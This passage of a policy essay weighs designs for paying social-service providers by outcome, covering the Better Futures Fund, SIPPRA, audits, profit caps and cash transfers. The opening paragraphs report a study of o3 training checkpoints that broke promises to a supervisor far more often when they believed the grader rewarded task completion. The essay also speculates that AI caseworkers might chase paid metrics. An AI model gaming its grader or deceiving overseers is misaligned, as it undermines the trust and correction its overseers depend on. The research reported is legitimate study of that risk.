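A second line of research examines what a model is trying to do when it performs well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training, before any safety training. It investigated whether the model was trying to do what its developers wanted or what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward. Both aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot show which one the model has.

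The researchers made copies of the same model and trained them further on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then got a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model's belief about the grader affected its behavior more as training went on.

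The models were unfinished, and the company's later safety training might have reduced the effect. The size of the trend also varied between tests. But Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as laboratories do more of this kind of training, because working out what the grader wants helps a model score well on almost every task.

An outcome contract also has a grader. If a company trained its AI caseworkers on paid outcomes, each questionnaire score or accepted tenancy record would be a reward, and the system might learn to pursue the record instead of finding the client a home. The experiment does not show that this would happen. A model that only reads about a payment rule in its instructions may not treat it as a grader, and nobody has tested this with real clients.

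ACCESS may provide some early evidence. Participating organisations must report patients' scores every quarter, but only the final score affects their pay. They must also keep reporting after an early success if they continue billing. If scores improve suddenly at the paid reading and slip back at the next one, the organisations or their software will have learned to target the reading that determines payment.

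## Which designs limit these failures, and how they compare with taxes and cash

In the running example, the company chooses the provider, the provider chooses whom to help, and the credit pays for every person housed. A government could change each of those rules, and two public programmes already apply some of the changes.

Britain's £500 million Better Futures Fund, the successor to the Life Chances Fund, took its first applications in September 2026. It aims to support up to 200,000 children, young people and family members in England over ten years, with about £2,500 of central government money for each. The American programme, which Congress created in 2018 through the Social Impact Partnerships to Pay for Results Act (SIPPRA), is much smaller and requires much stronger proof.

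### A pooled fund

Companies could pay into a single fund and earn the same credit whichever providers the fund chose. They could then no longer claim credit for donations they already make, look for the cheapest outcomes or pay their own subsidiaries.

The Better Futures Fund works roughly like this, but without a tax credit. An independent committee will choose the first projects in early 2027, according to *Better Futures Fund*, a web page by Social Investment Business, which runs the first round. Its guidance for applicants, *Better Futures Fund Round 1* (2026), lists companies among the bodies that may pay for outcomes. DCMS's *Better Futures Fund* (2026), the culture department's guidance for organisations bidding to run that round, normally lets them pay related organisations only for proven costs. An outcome credit would need the same rule for payments between a company and its subsidiary.

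The first round's budget sets aside £2.5 million of £39.8 million for administration, about 6%, not counting what projects spend on their own management. Pooling can also favour established organisations. At least one partner in each first-round bid must already have worked on such a contract, although the second round will be open to newcomers. Relabelling could also shift to the matching funds, because local councils and charities have to match the government's money and might count money they already spend on the same families.

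Pooling also removes the main reason for having a credit. If the credit rate is 1 and the company has no say over the provider, it pays $10 million whether it funds the pool or pays the tax, and the pool is an ordinary earmarked tax.

### Paying only for additional outcomes

With the costs and success rates from the creaming example, serving 750 easy cases and 250 hard ones costs $6.75 million and houses 100 additional people. If the government paid $10,000 for each additional person housed, the provider would receive $1 million and lose $5.75 million, so no provider would accept those terms. If housing one more person is worth $10,000 to the public, that is the right result, because the service costs $67,500 for each additional person housed.

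Suppose the government thinks a home is worth more, and pays $40,000 for each additional outcome, measured against a comparison group:

| What the provider does | Surplus at $10,000 per outcome | Surplus at $40,000 per additional outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Serves 750 easy and 250 hard cases | $1.25 million | −$2.75 million |
| Serves 1,000 easy cases | $3 million | −$4 million |
| Serves 750 easy cases and parks 250 hard ones | about $2.9 million | −$3 million |
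| Serves only the 250 hard cases | −$1 million | $0.25 million |

Only the hard cases are now worth serving, because an additional success costs $36,000 among them, compared with $120,000 among the easy cases. The company earns nothing by parking participants. It claims $2.5 million of credit and pays the other $7.5 million to the treasury. No other single change deals with deadweight, creaming and parking all at once.

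The drawback is that chance has a much larger effect on the provider's income. Suppose a lottery creates a comparison group as large as the provider's own, and the service works exactly as well as expected. Luck still moves both groups' results:

| Hard cases served | Expected payment | Likely range (95%) | Chance that the provider loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.5 million | $0.13 million to $0.87 million | 39% |
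| 250 | $2.5 million | $1.7 million to $3.3 million | 28% |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $8.4 million to $11.6 million | 12% |

A good small charity would lose money about two times in five. A very large comparison group drawn from government records would cut the middle provider's risk from 28% to about 21%. Pooling helps more, because 20 charities with 50 clients each have the same combined odds as one provider with 1,000. A fund or coordinating company could hold the outcome contract and pay the charities fixed fees. Anastasiu and colleagues found that the intermediary in the Mental Health and Employment Partnership turned its own financial incentives into coaching and achievable targets for providers.

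The Better Futures Fund has not adopted payment by difference. Projects will agree their own outcomes, and the department will evaluate the fund's impact separately. According to the guidance page *Better Futures Fund*, a feasibility study will run until December 2027, and work on the full evaluation strategy will take place during 2027. But the second round, which will distribute most of the money, opens in summer 2027. If projects start before evaluators have chosen comparison groups, the new fund could end with as few usable comparisons as the Life Chances Fund.

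### What strict proof costs

SIPPRA pays a state or local government only if an independent evaluator shows that the project caused the outcome. The latest rules are in a draft, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2026). Evaluators should use a randomised trial where they can, or a carefully matched comparison where they cannot. The federal payment may not exceed what the outcome is worth to the federal budget over ten years:

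value = fall in federal spending + rise in federal revenue

(The draft prints the spending term the wrong way round, so a saving would count as a loss. That is presumably a slip.)

These rules also cover displacement, which most of the evaluations described earlier could not measure. If someone leaves a programme and a person on the waiting list takes their place, applicants should not count a saving. Applicants must also consider whether the people they train will push other workers out of jobs.

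The drawback is that the price leaves out any gain that does not show up in the federal budget. Helping a homeless man claim benefits he had never applied for would raise federal spending, so it would reduce the value of the project that housed him. Savings to a state, however large, do not raise the limit on the federal payment.

A project passes if an 80% confidence interval around its estimated effect excludes zero, a looser test than the 95% interval researchers normally use. A project with no effect would appear to help by chance about one time in ten, compared with one time in 40 at 95%. The looser test allows smaller trials. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80%, a trial needs about 170 people in each group instead of 290.

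Even that is too strict for some supporters. America Forward (2026), which leads a coalition of nonprofits and has long backed SIPPRA, agreed in a letter to the Treasury that a level above 80% could shut out places with small samples, such as rural areas, and also asked for flexibility below 80%. It suggested adjusting the payment terms for weaker evidence instead of excluding projects that propose a lower level. That would avoid paying one project in full and another nothing when their results are nearly the same, but it would also pay for more results that were only luck.

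SIPPRA has supported few projects. Congress provided $100 million in 2018, and the first awards came in 2021. About $40 million was still unallocated after that round, according to Edinger's *Over $65M Requested in SIPPRA Pay for Success Applications*. The Treasury now has $11.8 million left for a third round, which it expects to be the last. Projects that win awards are paid only if they work. There seems to be no published count of projects that have earned a payment, and those from the second round have had little time to earn one.

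This record does not show that the projects failed. Small programmes are often slow to start, and strict rules may have kept out weak projects. But a government that wanted companies to pay for millions of outcomes a year could not run every contract this way.

### Paying only part of the fee by outcome

Tying only part of the payment to outcomes reduces what a provider can gain by gaming the measure, and gives it money to start work. Suppose the provider in the running example receives $4,000 for each person it enrols and $5,000 for each outcome. With 800 outcomes it still earns $8 million, but inventing an outcome now earns it half as much.

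However, parking becomes more attractive. Helping a hard case raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, which is now worth $1,250 to the provider instead of $2,500, while the help still costs $9,000. The fixed part of the fee therefore has to depend on verified services, such as caseworkers' visits, which means paying partly for outputs.

The Better Futures Fund requires at least half the payment under the main contract to depend on outcomes, according to Social Investment Business. The rule does not cover subcontracts, so a coordinating company can still pay its charities fixed fees. The evidence does not show that half is the right share. The best evidence comes from Dutch welfare-to-work contracts, where moving from partial to full payment by results appeared to increase job placements among readily employable people, but not to produce longer-lasting jobs.

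### Records that the provider does not control

A provider cannot simply invent an outcome that has to be proved from tax, benefit or hospital records. These records can also supply a comparison group and show what happens to people after the contract ends. For the Better Futures Fund, DCMS may collect names and other identifiers so that evaluators can link participants to data on their later earnings. In Kirklees, missing names spoiled one of the two available sets of records.

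America Forward objects that SIPPRA applicants have to show they can get federal data even though they don't know what data exist. It wants the Treasury to publish a list of the data and to arrange access to earnings, tax and health insurance records. The proposal is sensible and would cost little compared with the evaluations it would improve.

Official records can still mislead, as they did when American hospitals changed how they coded their patients. They also cover jobs and benefits much better than loneliness or fear, so relying on them would push contracts towards the outcomes they cover well. Homeless people may also have good reasons not to want a housing charity's records linked to the tax authority's.

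A scheme also needs better records. The Government Outcomes Lab's summary of the Life Chances Fund recommends tracking people as well as payments, so that five payments for one person do not look like five people helped. It also recommends recording original targets separately from later changes. Each project chose the main outcome on which the evaluators judged it, which was "not necessarily the hardest metric to achieve".

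### Random audits and recapture

Random audits deter fraud if the authority applies the error rate it finds to all of a provider's claims and adds a penalty. If each visit costs $200, checking 50 addresses costs $10,000, or about 0.1% of the $8 million in the example. The main drawback is the risk of punishing honest providers by mistake, which an appeal and a second visit can reduce.

Who has to repay also affects whether the public recovers its money. A charity has usually spent the money by the time an auditor finds a problem, and may have no assets. If the treasury recaptures the credit from the company instead, recovery is more likely, and the company has a reason to investigate its provider. Companies would probably respond by preferring large providers that could compensate them for a lost credit, which again puts small charities at a disadvantage.

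### Capped returns

Limits on profit address capture. Charities in the Better Futures Fund must already keep their assets for their social purpose. A business that provides services must accept a similar restriction and must pay out less than half of its after-tax profit. These rules apply to the organisations that deliver the service and do not limit what an investor may earn.

Suppose the government capped the provider's surplus in the running example at 10% of its costs. The provider could earn at most $675,000 from serving the mixed group and $600,000 from serving 1,000 easy cases, so creaming would no longer pay. But it could then raise its surplus by raising its costs. Developers exploited the same incentive under the Low-Income Housing Tax Credit (LIHTC). A profit cap therefore requires cost audits, which a fixed price per outcome makes unnecessary.

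Another way to limit investors' returns is for the government to borrow the money for a service itself instead of having private investors fund it directly, as in a human capital performance bond (HuCap bond). Jeff Boles and Patsy Kraeger proposed one for Phoenix, Arizona, in a poster for the Government Outcomes Lab's 2026 conference. The city would borrow $15 million to $20 million at ordinary municipal rates and pay community organisations to provide shade, food and job placements in 8 to 12 poor areas. An independent evaluator would check the results, and the city would release later rounds of money only if earlier ones met their targets. The city could also claw back payments for work that was not done.

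A bond backed by the city's credit would probably be cheaper than private finance for a social impact bond, because lenders don't depend on the project's success. But the city has to repay them even if the project achieves nothing, so it loses the protection that New York had at Rikers Island. Clawing money back from small community organisations would be difficult. A threat to withhold the next round of funding is more believable, but carrying it out would punish local residents as well as the provider.

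The targets are also weak. The first two years' targets include 25 shaded acres and 20 food sites, which are outputs rather than outcomes. A later target, 5% fewer heat-related visits to emergency departments, could be met or missed because of the weather. The poster cites a return of more than 600% from a forerunner in Minnesota, but Minnesota does not seem to have issued any of the bonds its legislature authorised in 2011. The figure probably describes earlier job-training contracts.

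### Delayed payment

Paying for lasting results addresses the problem of tenants who lose their homes in month thirteen. Suppose the provider receives $5,000 when a tenant has been housed for a year and another $5,000 two years later if she is still there. The provider would then have a reason to choose landlords who will not raise the rent as soon as the first payment arrives.

Waiting costs money, because an investor who wants 8% a year would need about $5,830 to accept a two-year delay in a $5,000 payment. Evaluators also lose touch with people who move, and unrelated events have more time to affect the result. SIPPRA deals with this by tracking people for a shorter period and projecting the outcome's value for up to ten years. This allows earlier payment, but the public is paying partly for a forecast.

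The Better Futures Fund allows claims until March 2036, so an early project could be paid for results over several years. Whether this happens depends on the outcomes chosen for each project.

### A say for the people served

Clients know things that the payer and the verifier do not, such as whether a flat is damp or a caseworker has stopped calling. In Kirklees, clients took part in focus groups, helped recruit staff and worked as peer mentors, which Anastasiu and colleagues count among the reasons the service became more personal. The evaluation did not isolate the effect of this involvement. Its original design also left out participants' views, though a later project led by peer researchers partly made up for this.

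The first application form for the Better Futures Fund covers the payers, partners, areas and intended outcomes. It has no question about how the families concerned helped to choose those outcomes. Councils will represent local people to some extent, but they are also the payers.

A strong form of this remedy would let clients change provider or complain to someone with no stake in the payment. Asking clients to certify their own outcomes would be worse, because a provider could pay them to report success. The strongest form would let each client take the money instead of the service.

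### Taxing companies and funding services directly

In the simplest alternative, the company pays its $10 million levy and the government gives the same provider a grant. Serving the mixed group costs $6.75 million, which leaves $3.25 million for pensions or anything else. Under the credit, the public pays $8 million for the same work.

The credit could still be better value if payment by results improves the service enough. It costs $80,000 for each of the 100 additional outcomes. The grant costs less per additional outcome if it produces at least 85 of them, and more if it produces fewer. So payment by results has to raise the service's true effect by nearly a fifth to cover the provider's surplus, and by more if the contract needs extra management. If the provider creams, the credit costs $180,000 for each additional outcome, and the grant is much cheaper.

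Nobody has measured that improvement cleanly, even in Kirklees. Grants also have a poor record, since officials often renew them without checking whether the service works. But a government can run a trial of a grant-funded service and close the service if it doesn't work. SIPPRA's evaluation grants, worth up to 15% of a project's award, are one way to pay for such a trial. In the second round, New York City received $825,000 for evaluation alongside a $5.5 million project grant, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FY2024 SIPPRA Awards*.

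### Giving people cash

Cash avoids many of the failures described so far, because there is no outcome to exaggerate and no provider to choose the easiest clients, though somebody still has to check who is eligible. Dividing the example's $8 million among its 1,000 people would give each person $8,000.

Cash benchmarking compares an aid programme with cash transfers of equal cost. Craig McIntosh and Andrew Zeitlin used it in Rwanda to test two programmes funded by the US aid agency, USAID. In the first trial, a child nutrition and health programme raised families' savings but did not improve children's growth, anaemia or diet within about a year. Cash transfers that cost the same did not improve these outcomes either, though they helped families pay off debts and buy productive assets. Only a much larger transfer, of more than $500 per household, improved diets and made children slightly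 taller and heavier for their age.

The second trial compared job training for poor young people with cash. Training increased hours worked, savings and well-being. Cash of equal cost did too, and also raised income and consumption. Training did better only on knowledge of business. So a programme that had passed an ordinary trial against no help looked worse than cash. An outcome credit that paid for hours worked would still have rewarded it.

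Rwanda's prices and poverty are very different from those of rich countries, and American results are more mixed. In 2024 OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, reported on 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois who received $1,000 a month for three years. They spent more on food, rent, transport and helping others than 2,000 people who received $50 a month. But stress and food insecurity improved mainly in the first year, and physical health did not improve. The $1,000 group worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the $50 group, and their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower.

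Working less is a drawback if jobs are plentiful and tax revenue is needed. In a highly automated economy it would matter less, and it could leave more work for others.

Baby's First Years gave 400 low-income American mothers $333 a month from their child's birth and 600 others $20 a month. Earlier results showed that the larger payment led mothers to spend more money on their children and more time on activities such as reading. But results published in 2025 showed no detectable gain at age four in language, self-control, behaviour or brain activity. Government payments during the pandemic may have narrowed the difference between the groups. Still, the trial weakens the claim that modest cash payments alone will improve young children's development.

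In Vancouver, Ryan Dwyer, Jiaying Zhao and colleagues gave 50 homeless people a single payment of 7,500 Canadian dollars. Over the following year, they spent on average 99 fewer days homeless than a comparison group of 65. But the researchers had excluded people with severe addiction or mental illness and those who had been homeless for a long time, so the participants resembled the easy cases in the running example.

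The Denver Basic Income Project gave more than 800 homeless people either about $12,000 over a year or $50 a month. After ten months, between 43% and 48% of each group had a home of their own. Many people had stopped answering the surveys, so a moderate effect is hard to rule out. The result also shows that a gross count can mislead, because a contract paying for each person housed would have paid out whichever amount people received.

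If a mentoring programme does not change the measured outcome, the client may have gained nothing. But a mother who received $333 a month has still spent it on things she thought her family needed, even if her child's test scores do not change. Under an outcome credit, the public pays nothing for the failed mentoring, but the credit cannot count the mother's gain from the cash.

### When a credit could still be better

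Cash works least well where people cannot buy what they need individually. Trammell and Ho give three standard reasons for providing something directly instead of giving people money: people may choose badly, their choices affect others, and a large buyer may get a lower price. They are writing about ownership of capital, but the same reasons apply here. Supportive housing for somebody with a serious illness needs staff, a building and willing landlords, which a person cannot arrange with $8,000. This is a reason to provide the service, but a government could fund it by grant instead of through corporate credits.

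The case for paying for that service by outcome is strongest when hardly anybody would achieve the outcome unaided, the result appears in records the provider does not control, the outcome is valuable in itself, and nobody yet knows the best way to achieve it. Denver's supportive housing met most of these conditions. Helping recently laid-off workers find jobs in a booming town does not meet the first condition, because most of them would soon find work anyway.

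The case for adding a tax credit to payment by outcome is mainly political. If a legislature would spend the levy on something else, or cut it after the next election, a credit might fund services that would not otherwise exist, and companies and charities would both defend it. Supporters can add that SIPPRA pays only for results that evaluators have validated, which America Forward (2024) contrasts with typical federal grants. *Social Outcomes Partnerships & The Better Futures Fund*, by Better Society Capital, a British investor in these contracts, puts their public value at nearly £9 for every £1 spent. The investor has an interest in that figure, which also depends heavily on the counterfactual. If the £9 counted every outcome and only one in eight was additional, as in the running example, the return would be about £1.13.

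The case against the credit is that the remedies leave the company with nothing useful to do except send money, which it can do by paying a tax. An independent fund would choose the provider, an evaluator would measure the difference the provider made, and an auditor would check the records. Giving the company a larger role would bring back the opportunities for relabelling and self-dealing that the remedies remove.

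The political argument is also weaker for a credit that pays only for additional outcomes. WOTC shows that companies will defend a credit that pays them for what they already do. A credit for additional outcomes would give them no more than the levy they already owed, so it is much less clear that they would defend it.
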